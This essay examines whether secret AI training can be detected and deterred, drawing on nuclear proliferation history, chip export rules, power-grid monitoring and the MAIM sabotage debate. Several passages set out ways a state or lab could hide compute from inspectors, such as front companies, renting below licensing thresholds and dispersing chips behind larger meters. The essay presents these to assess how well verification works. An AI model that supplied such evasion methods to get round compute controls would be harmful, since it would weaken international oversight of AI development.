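The comparison with encryption is much weaker for weights that a company keeps to itself. The mathematics of strong encryption was public, so a competent programmer in Finland or Israel could write a new program without stealing anything. Nobody can reproduce a frontier model from a published paper without the chips and money to train it. Exporting the weights as a printed book would also fail, because at 3,000 characters a page a terabyte would fill more than 300 million pages. Secrecy can therefore keep a capability from people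 who could not easily recreate it, but only for as long as the laboratory can protect the weights and nobody publishes anything as good.

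## Could intelligence services find a secret training effort?

A barred buyer who can neither steal nor download a good enough model has to train one. Training a frontier model takes a large building full of chips, and intelligence services have spent decades looking for buildings that governments wanted to hide. Their record on nuclear programmes is mixed. They found several secret sites, missed others for years and once reported a programme that no longer existed.

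### Four nuclear searches

Before the 1991 Gulf War, IAEA inspectors visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites and missed most of its secret programme, including the work on the weapon itself. American planners began the air war with two nuclear targets on their list, but inspectors later found more than twenty sites. Inspectors learned much more after Iraq's defeat gave them access. A defector described an enrichment method that Western agencies had overlooked, and inspectors seized documents on weapon design.

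In October 2002 American agencies judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. They relied heavily on its purchases of aluminium tubes, which the CIA took for centrifuge parts but which Iraq wanted for rockets. IAEA inspectors returned that November and reported in March 2003 that they had found no evidence of a revival. Investigators who searched the country after the invasion confirmed this, concluding that the programme had ended in 1991.

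Syria built a reactor in its eastern desert and hid its shape inside a plain outer building. American satellites had photographed the building, but analysts could not identify it until 2007, when Israel shared photographs taken inside. Israel bombed the reactor that September.

An Iranian exile group revealed the enrichment plant at Natanz in August 2002, although Western agencies may already have known about it. Iran later began building a smaller plant inside a mountain at Fordow. American, British and French agencies found it during construction, and the three countries' leaders announced it in September 2009. American officials said they had watched the site for years before they were confident of its purpose. The agencies probably combined satellite pictures with human sources.

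In past nuclear cases, intelligence services usually confirmed what a secret site was for through someone with access to it. Satellite images helped show them where to look. Purchase records alone misled analysts in 2002, when they mistook Iraq's order for rocket tubes for evidence of a centrifuge programme. The agencies did better against Khan's network, where they had informants inside it as well as shipping records.

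The final stages of building a nuclear weapon are especially hard to detect because they can take place in small laboratories, whereas making the nuclear material requires large plants or produces detectable emissions (Allison and Herzog, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*). Governments have therefore concentrated on the material.

Four cases are too few to estimate an error rate. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviews a wider set, but of inspection systems rather than intelligence estimates. The IAEA's original system concentrated on declared sites and repeatedly failed to detect secret ones, though in every case others discovered the weapons programme or the state abandoned it before it had a bomb. The stronger system that followed has no known major failure. This is encouraging, but the system has faced only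 a few known attempts to cheat, and the record would not include a programme that nobody found. The IAEA also relies on national intelligence agencies for tips about where to look, so they deserve some of the credit for its successes.

### How big is the target?

Running 100,000 H100-class chips takes 140 MW, at about 1.4 kW per chip including cooling and other overheads. That is roughly as much power as 117,000 American homes use.

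A bomb programme can be much smaller. R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear scientist at MIT, describes a centrifuge plant that could enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year and would fit in a high-school cafeteria and run on a single diesel generator (quoted in Milan, *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons*). If that generator produced one megawatt, the data centre would need 140 times as much power. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) calls detecting a secret centrifuge programme "enormously difficult".

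The comparison makes AI training look easier to find than it may be, because it sets the smallest useful centrifuge plant against a big data centre. A buyer willing to train more slowly could use fewer chips. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, calculates that about 20,000 H100s running constantly for two years could perform 10^27 operations while drawing 32 MW. With 100,000 chips, the same run would take about five months. The smaller site is still far larger than a school cafeteria, and rivals may have long since overtaken its model by the time training ends.

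### What does a training effort give off?

| Trace | Who might notice it | How a builder could hide it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip purchases | Manufacturers, customs officers, banks | Front companies and many small orders |
| Power and cooling | Electricity companies, satellites | Private generators, or a site that already uses a lot of power |
| Construction | Satellites, contractors, planning offices | An existing building, or one underground |
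| Network traffic | Telephone and internet companies, eavesdropping agencies | Encryption, or keeping all the chips in one building |
| Hiring | Universities, recruiters, rival laboratories | Staff from a laboratory that already exists |
| Insiders | Foreign agents, journalists, schemes that reward informants | Fewer staff, with stricter vetting |

Purchases are a good place to start because so few companies make the chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them. Epoch AI located the buildings that housed only about 15 per cent, partly because it looked only for large sites. Of the 4.5 million chips without a named owner, it attributed 1.12 million to China as a country, and the rest belonged to smaller companies and unknown owners. A secret cluster of 100,000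 chips would be about 2 per cent of that 4.5 million, so it could quite easily go unnoticed.

A 140 MW site would be harder to hide from satellites. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably detect data centres from about 10 MW, a fourteenth of that size. The main clue is the cooling equipment. Infrared images can provide another, because a busy data centre may stay at nearly the same temperature day and night.

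A builder could try to avoid this by putting the data center underwater. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that 100,000 H100s could in principle train a model on the seabed, but large training runs need a lot of hands-on repair, which is extremely difficult there. Governments would be most likely to notice during construction, since few workshops make suitable pressure vessels and the ships that lay power cables broadcast their positions. A data center in a mine would be much easier to maintain, could have its own power supply, and might pass for an ordinary mining project during excavation. The obvious precedent for building underground is Fordow, which intelligence agencies found before it opened.

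Hiring can also reveal a secret project. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov guessed that the United States was working on a bomb because American physicists had stopped publishing about nuclear fission. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, few enough that a rival intelligence service could notice if several hundred changed jobs or stopped publishing. This evidence is becoming less useful because leading laboratories already keep much of their work secret, and because AI systems, which are much easier to copy and hide than a team of scientists, are taking over more of the research.

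### Why can't a satellite see what a data centre is training?

Finding the building that houses a training effort reveals less than finding a nuclear facility. Nuclear inspectors can wipe a surface and analyse the particles, and the IAEA found traces of uranium at the Syrian site even after the bombing. Chips leave no such residue, and they do much the same arithmetic for a chatbot, a weather forecast or a military planning system. The finished weights are a file that the owner can move elsewhere.

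*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers it unlikely that satellites could even distinguish an AI data centre from any other kind. Electricity meter readings are more useful. Parshall cites work by Kimpson, Baker and Graham finding that the pattern of a data centre's power use over time can distinguish training from running a finished model. That would help an inspector who suspected that a site claiming only to serve customers was training a model. But the pattern does not identify the model, and a foreign agency would first have to obtain the readings.

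Financial records offer another clue. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that investigators might be suspicious of a major AI company that said it had used $1 billion worth of computing for weather simulations. To confirm their suspicion, they would need a person inside the project or access to its computers, much as analysts needed the photographs from inside the Syrian reactor.

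The chip controls raise a different problem because much of the training is not secret. Chinese laboratories announce their models and often publish the weights. American officials want to know whose chips trained a model and how the laboratory got them, and satellite images of a data center can't show that either.

### Could a known building provide cover?

The simplest place to hide a training run is probably a data centre that everybody already knows about. A cloud company with a busy 500 MW campus could give 140 MW to a secret project without new construction or a conspicuous rise in power use, so the site would look much the same from outside. Keeping the project secret would depend on the staff, the customer records and what the company told inspectors.

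Factories are much worse cover for a project of that size. Parshall assumes that hidden chips would attract attention if they used more than a fifth of the host site's electricity. By that rule, 20,000 chips would need a host that uses at least 150 MW on average. The United States has only about fifty industrial sites that large, including refineries, steel mills and metal smelters, all in heavily documented industries. A 140 MW project would need a host that uses 700 MW, and very few factories anywhere use that much.

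Smaller groups of chips can be hidden in many more places. Parshall estimates that fewer than a thousand American sites could hide 2,048 chips, while about 235,000 could hide 16. These estimates cover only the number of suitable buildings, and an owner would still have to agree to take part.

### What if the chips are in a hundred places?

Developers usually train a large model in one building because the chips have to exchange updates constantly. DiLoCo, a method published in 2023, lets them exchange updates less often. Each group of chips, or "island", trains its own full copy of the model for a while before exchanging updates with the others, so the islands can be far apart and use ordinary network connections. But each island needs enough memory for the whole model, and nobody knows exactly how much efficiency the method loses at frontier scale.

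Parshall asked whether a government could find such islands inside its own country. The smallest in the study has 16 H100s and draws about 26 kW with cooling, as much as 20 American homes, so a house would be a poor place for it. About 943,000 of America's 5.9 million commercial buildings average more than 25 kW, but most of them use power mainly when people are at work, while an island runs around the clock. In a sample of 796 buildings with an average load of at least 50 kW, only six had a load as flat as an island's would be. An electricity company could list the buildings with flat loads and send someone to check them.

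A careful operator would put each island behind the meter of a much larger customer, so inspectors would have to visit possible hosts at random. The table gives Parshall's estimates for an operator with 16-chip islands, no limit on memory and two years to finish. In these estimates, the inspectors want a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one island in that time.

| Size of training run | Islands needed | Inspections a year |
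|---|---|---|
| 10^25 calculations | 13 | 24,112 |
| 10^26 calculations | 131 | 2,649 |
| 10^27 calculations | 1,313 | 267 |

The middle row covers random inspections of hosts, which work like the random checks on chips in a data centre. With 131 islands among 235,000 possible hosts, about one host in 1,800 is hiding one, and inspectors need roughly 5,300 visits over two years for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one island. Bigger runs are easier to catch because they need more hiding places. For comparison, the American workplace safety agency carries out about 30,000 inspections a year.

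These figures assume that an inspector who enters the right building always finds the chips. If inspectors missed the chips half the time, they would need about twice as many visits. Parshall also considers islands hidden only in much larger hosts, which raises the number of visits for the smallest run to nearly 40,000 a year.

Using many sites creates other risks for the operator. Each 16-chip island needs about one hands-on repair a year, so 131 islands would need at least one or two technicians. Electricians, building managers and internet providers might also notice the equipment. Any of these people could tell someone about it, even if inspectors never visited.

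The more serious limitation is that Parshall assumes the government can trust the meter readings and enter the buildings, as American officials might in Ohio. American officials could do neither in China. A foreign intelligence service would have to steal the data from the electricity company and use agents to visit the buildings. The study also leaves out islands that generate their own power.

### The cannabis growers of British Columbia

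Utilities have found hidden loads of about this size. By the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 GWh of electricity a year. BC Hydro, the provincial utility, compared the power entering parts of its network with the power recorded by customers' meters downstream. A gap suggested that someone had bypassed a meter. Parshall estimates that there were about 4,000 sites at the peak, each drawing 20 to 40 kW, and that BC Hydro cut the annual theft by more than 80 per cent.

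BC Hydro's method worked because the growers were stealing electricity. A secret laboratory that paid its electricity bills would leave no gap between the two measurements, so the method would be little help and investigators would have to rely on the laboratory's unusually steady load.

Utilities have also caught paying customers this way. Sacramento's utility flagged customers who averaged more than 3.8 kW, about a seventh of a 16-chip island's load, and gave lists to the police. In 2018 a utility in Washington State looked for sustained rises in power use to find people mining cryptocurrency at home. These searches worked on households, where a few kilowatts stand out, so they are weaker evidence that a utility would notice such a load in an office block or a factory.

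### Renting chips in another country

A Chinese laboratory that can rent chips abroad doesn't need to smuggle them. When the United States tightened its controls in October 2023, it stopped Chinese companies from buying advanced chips for their own foreign data centres. CSET pointed out at the time that they could still rent the same chips from cloud companies based outside China, including American ones. By November 2026 Chinese companies were training models in data centres in countries such as Malaysia and Thailand, according to The Straits Times' *US to curb China’s access to AI chips* (2026).

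The rule of 19 November 2026 was meant to close this gap by requiring licences for chips bound for data centres that provide "significant" computing to Chinese companies. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), it also covers customers with headquarters in Macau or any country under an American arms embargo, and it applies even if a data centre takes on such customers after the chips arrive. Officials decide each application on its merits. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP).

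TPP measures how much arithmetic a chip can do. It is the number of operations the chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. If a chip can handle numbers of several lengths, BIS uses whichever gives the highest result. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) lists the H100 at 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers:

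1,979 × 8 = 15,832 TPP per chip

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 760 chips

At 1.4 kW each, 760 H100s would draw only about 1.1 MW, far below what satellites can reliably detect. Under Parshall's efficiency assumptions, they would take a little over six months to perform 10^25 calculations and more than five years to perform 10^26. A developer staying under the threshold could therefore train a modest model but not a frontier one, at least at a single site.

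It takes fewer of the newer chips to reach the limit. IFP's figures imply about 54,000 TPP for Nvidia's B300, so 222 of them would reach it. Much of that score comes from the chip's speed with 4-bit numbers, which IFP said in December 2025 that laboratories were not yet fully using in training. For 8-bit training, 222 B300s would do the work of about 500 H100s, so a customer who stayed under the limit could do less training with B300s than with H100s.

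A laboratory could try to get round the threshold by renting from several companies. To assemble 20,000 H100s, it would need at least 27 separate sites, each just below the limit, and it would have to train across them with a method like DiLoCo. The rule adds together "linked" data centres, which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources and work as a unified whole. It is less clear how the rule applies when 27 unrelated companies each see one medium-sized customer and only the customer knows that the jobs are connected.

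Renting chips under a false name would be simpler. The licence requirement depends on what the exporter knows, so a front company in Singapore could rent the chips and pass on the access. But rented chips, unlike smuggled ones, have an outside owner who can see who pays and how heavily the customer uses them, and who can cut off access within minutes. Scher suggests using financial intelligence to look for chip rentals by suspicious organisations, which seems more promising here than satellites.

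The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products or videos for users, and this exemption will be difficult to police. A data center operator may have trouble telling whether a Chinese customer is improving a video recommender or training a general model on the same machines, particularly if the customer encrypts its work.

Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter chip licensing. The first real test of the rule will be how many of these data centres apply for a licence.

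### What has anyone tested?

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for policing an international agreement on AI. They divided the work into watching known data centres, tracking new chips and finding hidden ones. They judge that finding hidden chips would be the first of these to fail as models need less computing, because a small site looks like any other building. Chip tracking is less affected. If governments tracked every new chip from the factory, they would have to search only for chips that went missing before tracking began.

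*Verifying International Agreements on AI* similarly concludes that inspections would probably struggle to find a small, well-hidden cluster, but that whistleblowers and a record of who has held each chip could still reveal it. Suppliers of specialised cooling and electrical equipment could provide further leads.

Scher lists 28 measures, including interviews with researchers, international search warrants and sting operations in which investigators pose as a secret project. Some of these measures have precedents. The US Securities and Exchange Commission has paid informants more than $2 billion since 2010, which suggests large rewards can persuade insiders to report financial crime. Scher adds that asylum for an informant's family might help in a dictatorship. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows inspections at short notice with no right of refusal, but no member has ever used that power.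 A state would be subject to such inspections only if it had joined an agreement that allowed them.

The technical tests have been run under fairly easy conditions. Epoch AI's search showed how much public records and satellite images can reveal about data centres, but most of the owners were not trying to hide. Parshall used recordings from the Caltech campus and found that comparing upstream and downstream meters would make a sudden 26 kW rise five to seven times the usual background, even during the day. No public data was available from the less precise equipment that utilities normally use to protect their lines, so the method's accuracy with that equipment is still an estimate.

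A government could set up a tougher test quite cheaply by running 16 chips in an office building and asking a team that doesn't know the address to find them.

### Which buyers would a service find?

American agencies could probably find any new Chinese data centre big enough for frontier training. China has little reason to hide one, since it would be legal there. The agencies would have much more trouble learning whether part of a commercial campus was working for the army. For that, they would need an informant or access to the campus's computers.

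A Chinese company that rents computing power abroad is easier to identify, because the provider keeps records and may cooperate so that it can keep buying American chips. The company is more likely to stay hidden if it uses front companies and splits the work among several providers.

A new 140 MW site would be hard to hide in Iran and harder in North Korea, which is short of electricity. A thousand chips in an existing tunnel would be easier to hide because they would need only about 1.4 MW. They could perform 10^26 calculations in roughly four years, which is slow but might be enough for a state that wanted a specialised military model. Intelligence services would have their best chance of detecting the effort while the state was buying the chips, as they did with Libya's centrifuges.

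A terrorist group that runs a published model on one server gives intelligence services almost nothing to find. Small research projects are nearly as hard to find. Scher cites an estimate that developers could have produced about half of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with the computing power of fewer than eight H100 chips. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

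## What has sabotage or military force achieved?

Sabotage and military attacks usually delayed secret nuclear weapons programmes, but people still argue about by how much, and some of the targets hid their later work better. States have rarely attacked nuclear sites, as Fuhrmann notes in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, so any lesson must come from a handful of cases.

### Faulty parts and a computer worm

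Intelligence agencies can sometimes sabotage a smuggled shipment and let it through. The New York Times reported in 2008 that sabotaged equipment had reached customers of the Khan network, possibly with the help of informants inside the network. In 2006 about 50 centrifuges broke at once at Natanz, Iran's main enrichment plant. The head of Iran's atomic energy organisation blamed tampering with imported electrical equipment and said Iran now had to check such imports before using them.

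There is no reliable public estimate of the delay. Iran planned to install thousands of centrifuges, so losing 50 can't have mattered much. The checking may have delayed Iran more, because a buyer who has received one bad part has to distrust the rest.

Stuxnet, a computer worm that researchers discovered in 2010, did more damage at Natanz. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither has officially admitted it. David Abecassis's *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the AI safety institute MIRI, says the worm probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have. Officials in the Obama administration estimated the delay at 18 months to two years. Outside experts were more doubtful, because Iran replaced the broken machines within months and its stock of enriched uranium kept growing.

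### Did bombing Iraq's reactor backfire?

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, an unfinished reactor near Baghdad that France was building for Iraq. For years people cited the raid as proof that bombing works, because Iraq still had no nuclear weapon when the Gulf War began ten years later.

Using Iraqi sources, Braut-Hegghammer concludes in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the attack set off a secret weapons programme that had not existed before. The attack also forced Iraq to take a slower and more difficult route, enriching uranium instead of making plutonium in a reactor. Even so, and despite great inefficiency, a decade later Iraq was on the verge of being able to build a weapon.

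Reiter, in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq*, doubts that the raid on the Osiraq reactor delayed Iraq much. The reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium for a bomb, and Iraq would probably have lost its foreign fuel supply if it had tried. After the raid, the nuclear programme grew from about 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. RealClearWorld's *The New Conventional Wisdom on Osirak?* (2012) quotes several scholars who think the attack made Saddam Hussein more determined to get a bomb.

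There is also a reasonable case that the strike helped. Peter Ford's study for the US Air Force, *Israel's Attack on Osiraq*, finds that it delayed Iraq's programme and drew international attention to the country. *Striking Osirak*, an opinion piece in The Jerusalem Post, argues that the delay lasted until the 1991 war. The growth figures don't show that the strike caused the expansion, because Iraq had other reasons to want a bomb, including a long war with Iran, and might have expanded the programme anyway. Reiter's argument also relies on outsiders noticing any misuse of the reactor. The IAEA's record in Iraq was poor, although plutonium production would have been harder to hide at a site with many French engineers.

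The evidence that Israel's raid drove Iraq's nuclear work into secrecy is stronger than the evidence that it made the programme bigger. Nobody can say firmly how long the raid delayed the programme, because that depends on what Iraq would have done with a working reactor. Israel was also partly lucky, because Iraq's invasion of Kuwait led to the war and the inspections that ended the programme.

### Syria stopped, and Iran closed its doors

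Israel's attack on Syria in September 2007, which destroyed a disguised and nearly finished reactor, looks like the clearest success. Syria denied that the building was a reactor, cleared the site and put up another building there. Outsiders have found no sign that it built a replacement reactor. The bombing may not be the only reason, because Syria had relied on North Korean help, had far less money and expertise than Iraq, and was in a civil war from 2011.

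Iran is the largest case, and its outcome is the least settled. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in a 12-day campaign. Soon afterwards, leaked American intelligence put the delay to Iran's nuclear program at a few months, while the Pentagon said one to two years. Both estimates predate a second campaign in 2026. In October 2026 Rafael Grossi, head of the IAEA, said there was no evidence that Iran had repaired the damage, according to Free Press Journal's *Iran Has Not Rebuilt Nuclear Sites Hit By US-Israel Strikes* (2026).

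But the plants were only part of the programme. Grossi was still worried about 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, most of the way to weapons grade. Ynet reported in *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) that experts think Iran may still have enough uranium for up to ten bombs after further processing.

Iran has also kept IAEA inspectors away from the bombed sites. In November 2026 the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused it of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). The IAEA is "increasingly concerned" about another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, which Iran declared in 2025 but has never let the agency inspect (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). The agency does not know exactly where the plant is or whether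 it holds nuclear material (The National, *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant*, 2026). The bombing slowed Iran down, but other governments now know much less about what remains.

### Could the threat of sabotage restrain an AI race?

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), proposes using the threat of such attacks to keep the peace between great powers. They argue that no great power would let a rival be the first to get superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, because the winner might dominate everyone else. Each would sabotage a rival's project before it got that far, and since each would expect this, neither would try. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

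The argument needs four premises:

1. Rivals can see a dangerous project in time.
2. An attack would set the project back by a useful amount.
3. The state running the project believes that the attack would come.
4. The attack would not grow into a much larger war.

It also assumes that a small lead can become decisive. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* (2025), doubted this, pointing out that China was only about six months behind and could probably steal an American model. Hendrycks and Khoja, in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), replied that the gap could widen very quickly once AI systems do AI research without human help, a process they call an "intelligence recursion".

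Unlike nuclear deterrence, which depends on retaliation, MAIM depends on attacking first. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves compare MAIM to American efforts against Iran's nuclear programme, so the nuclear cases are a fair test of it.

| Case | What the attacker could see | What survived | How the target responded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet | A plant that the IAEA inspected | Most of the centrifuges | Replaced its losses |
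| Iraq, 1981 | A reactor that France was building openly | Scientists and money | Went underground, with no counter-attack |
| Syria, 2007 | A disguised building, and photographs of its inside | Nothing that outsiders have identified as a second reactor | Denied everything, with no counter-attack |
| Iran, 2025 and 2026 | Known plants, but not the exact site at Isfahan | Perhaps much of the enriched uranium | Fired missiles and shut out inspectors |

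### Would rivals see it coming?

Attackers could usually see the building they wanted to hit but had much more trouble seeing what happened after the strike. AI adds a further difficulty, because a large data centre is easy to find but the abilities of the model inside are not. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that counting chips and data centres misses improvements in algorithms. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, surprised senior American officials for that reason. Progress might also come too fast for spies to report, or be spread over too many laboratories to follow. A government may then lose the race because it underestimates its rival, or start a war over a commercial cloud service because it overestimates it.

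Abecassis adds that a state could approach a forbidden threshold in many small steps, none of which would seem to justify an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues say the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand inspections. Abecassis finds this circular, because a state cannot make that threat precisely until it can see whether its rival has crossed the line, and it may need inspections to see that.

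Hendrycks and Khoja answer that an intelligence recursion would probably take months or years to produce superintelligence, long enough for rivals to notice. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need exact thresholds, since no rival has used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid even though the United States has never said precisely how it would respond. This is a good reply about thresholds in general, but a laboratory could automate its research without any outward sign, whereas a country usually notices when an attack cuts off its power.

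### Would an attack set the project back?

Bombing wrecked the plants that made Iran's enriched uranium but may have left the uranium itself intact. A finished AI model is even more likely to survive an attack, because its owner can keep copies of the weights in several places.

Copies also protect a model that is still in training. Developers regularly save its weights, so they can go back to the last saved version, as Abecassis points out. Suppose a laboratory plans a five-month training run and loses half its chips after four months. If it has an up-to-date copy elsewhere, the last month of work takes two months on the remaining chips, and the laboratory finishes one month late. If it has no copy, it must start again at half speed and finishes nine months late. (The example ignores the time needed to move the work, and assumes that half the chips do half the work.)

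An attack after training would achieve even less, because running the model takes far fewer chips than training it. Attackers would therefore want to act early, when they had the least evidence that the project was dangerous. Israel faced a similar choice at Osirak, and people still disagree about what that reactor was for.

Wildeford and Delaney add that a state can rebuild a data centre or move its training elsewhere. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that frontier projects need huge, expensive sites that would take a long time to protect, and that a rival who kept going would have to spend money on protection instead of research. They hope only to delay superintelligence for some years, until states can agree on something they can verify. A one-month delay would not help much with that, so their case depends on repeated attacks or on attacks that destroy a large share of a country's chips. A single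 strike would hurt a smaller sanctioned state more, since it would have to smuggle in replacement chips.

### Would anyone believe the threat?

Iraq, Syria and Iran all lacked nuclear weapons when they were attacked. The United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme before China's first test in 1964, but decided against it. China now has nuclear weapons, and its AI sites are spread over a large country. Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (2026) that neither side could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney think the attacker might be deterred, since the United States said in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike.

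A believable threat may still be too weak. Iskander Rehman and two colleagues at RAND observed that a state which gives up its project loses much the same as one whose project is sabotaged, so it might as well try. Some simple algebra shows the problem. Let *p* be the chance that an attack ends the project, *G* the gain if the project succeeds, and *C* the extra harm to the state if it fails, all compared with never trying. A state that weighs average outcomes will hold back only if:

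*p* × *C* > (1 − *p*) × *G*

If the gain is ten times the harm, the attack needs more than a 91 per cent chance of success. Stuxnet and the strikes on Iran fell well short of that. A cautious government might hold back at a lower chance. Otherwise the attacker has to raise *C* by threatening things other than the AI project, which Abecassis considers much more dangerous.

The nuclear record on deterrence is discouraging. After 1981 Israel declared that it would not let an enemy develop weapons of mass destruction, but Syria still built its reactor and Iran its enrichment plants. A list of attacks makes deterrence look less effective than it is, because it leaves out any state that the threat persuaded not to start. It does show, however, that determined governments will risk an attack.

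### Would the fighting stop there?

Iraq was already at war with Iran in 1981 and was in a poor position to take on another enemy. Israel did not officially acknowledge the Syrian raid for more than ten years, which made it easier for Syria not to respond. Iran did respond in June 2025, with missiles against Israel and an American base in Qatar, and by August 2026 the second campaign against Iran had been going on for five months.

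A conflict between nuclear powers could be far worse. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, warn that if AI projects become able to withstand covert sabotage, only the threat of missiles will be left, a dangerously unstable situation. Mazarr expects each side to watch the other with near-paranoia and to be tempted to strike on poor evidence. Hendrycks and Khoja say these dangers come from the race to superintelligence itself. They think MAIM would reduce them because states would agree on gradually harsher steps and give each other chances to back down.

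Experts disagree widely about how likely such an attack is. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, a RAND study, estimates that the probability of war is low and argues that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly than to prevent a rival's. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it hard to imagine a nuclear-armed state going to war over seemingly harmless research, but think it might if a rival were close to a decisive lead. This is a problem for MAIM, because the threat of a very unlikely attack will not deter anyone, and making an attack likely enough to deter also raises the risk of the war that might follow.

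Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid protecting their AI projects so heavily that rivals panic. The critics propose nearly the opposite. Mazarr wants the United States to protect and disperse its AI systems so that nobody gains by striking first, and to exchange promises with China not to attack. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also favour systems that can survive an attack.

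Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, suggest that the United States could make an attack less tempting by showing that it would not use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival. They accept that such a promise is hard to believe from a state that may soon be strong enough to break it. But a rival unsure whether the United States could dominate it, or would want to, may need only a little reassurance to decide that war is not worth the risk.

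## How much time do supply controls buy?

Supply controls usually delay a determined buyer rather than stop it for good, and the delay shrinks as the technology becomes easier to make domestically. In 2014 Kemp argued that nearly all states could already build a basic gas centrifuge without foreign help or materials that export controls could block. An advanced AI chip is much harder to make than a basic centrifuge, but the cost of reproducing a given AI model falls quickly, which could weaken controls on AI in the same way.

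### Twenty centrifuge programmes

Kemp's evidence is a history of 20 countries that acquired centrifuges, which also appears in his chapter of Sokolski's *Moving Beyond Pretense* (2014). Seventeen of the countries began with small, simple machines that export controls barely restrict, and 14 of those 17, without foreign help, made the machines good enough for weapons work.

The simple design came from the Soviet Union, where captured German and Austrian scientists helped perfect it in 1953. One of them, Gernot Zippe, rebuilt the centrifuge in the United States a few years later, and the US government published his reports. In a study that the National Security Archive (2012) later published, the contractor Union Carbide Nuclear Company wrote that "it would not be too difficult" to build a small secret plant. The company also judged that even Cuba could master centrifuges within eight years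 if a larger country helped. The US government tried to make centrifuge research secret across the West, but Zippe's reports were already in circulation.

According to Kemp, the British and American programmes that followed both started in 1960 with engineers who knew almost nothing about centrifuges and had the sort of tools a college workshop might have today. Neither ever had more than 15 technical staff, yet each had a design ready for mass production in about 15 months. All the programmes with known dates took 25 months on average, give or take 11. Australia's was the slowest of the independent programmes, at almost six years, but it never had more than six people working on it.

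A weapons programme then needs about 5,000 simple centrifuges to enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year, Kemp estimates. A workshop that made 20 a day would finish them in 250 working days, so an average programme could have its machines roughly three years after it began. It would still need uranium gas, a plant and a weapon design. In 1959 a German firm offered a similar centrifuge for the equivalent of $1,800 in 2012 money, so 5,000 would cost $9 million. In a passage that Milan reproduces, Kemp puts the cost of a whole plant at as little as $20 million.

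Export controls have little effect on a centrifuge this simple. By Kemp's account, they cover metal already shaped into rotor tubes but not unshaped metal. They also cover the electrical drives that spin the rotors, but the British ran their first centrifuges on hi-fi amplifiers. A catch-all control could stop the sale of such ordinary goods only if somebody already knew about the programme.

Kemp concludes that policy has to address why states want the bomb. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, he recommends easing the threats that frighten governments into seeking one and making nuclear weapons a source of shame instead of prestige. He would keep the controls. According to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), he thinks they still limit the spread of high-performance centrifuges and other routes to a bomb.

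Kemp's evidence is stronger for industrial countries than for poor ones. Most of the independent programmes were in countries such as Japan, Sweden and the Netherlands, and many began in the 1960s and 1970s, before the Nuclear Suppliers Group had a list of dual-use goods. It is reasonable to infer that a poor country could do the same today, since good machine tools and technical information are now much easier to get. Kemp also accepts that a state has to know how to run a research programme. Libya apparently did not, and perhaps Iraq did not either.

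### Did buying abroad slow the buyers down?

The states that most worried Western governments mostly did not build simple centrifuges of their own. Montgomery, in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, argues that the Khan network ended up slowing the spread of nuclear weapons. Khan's plans were incomplete, described a complicated machine, and came without its designers' practical knowledge. Pakistan dropped a simpler centrifuge to follow them and took six years over the design, compared with an average of two for simple home-grown centrifuges. Because Khan's customers used the same parts, investigators who understood one programme could recognise the others, and that knowledge later helped the saboteurs at Natanz.

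*Gas Centrifuges and Nuclear Proliferation* contradicts Kemp more directly. It says Pakistan, Iran and North Korea could not make centrifuges themselves and relied on foreign purchases. If so, supply controls work best against the states they are meant for.

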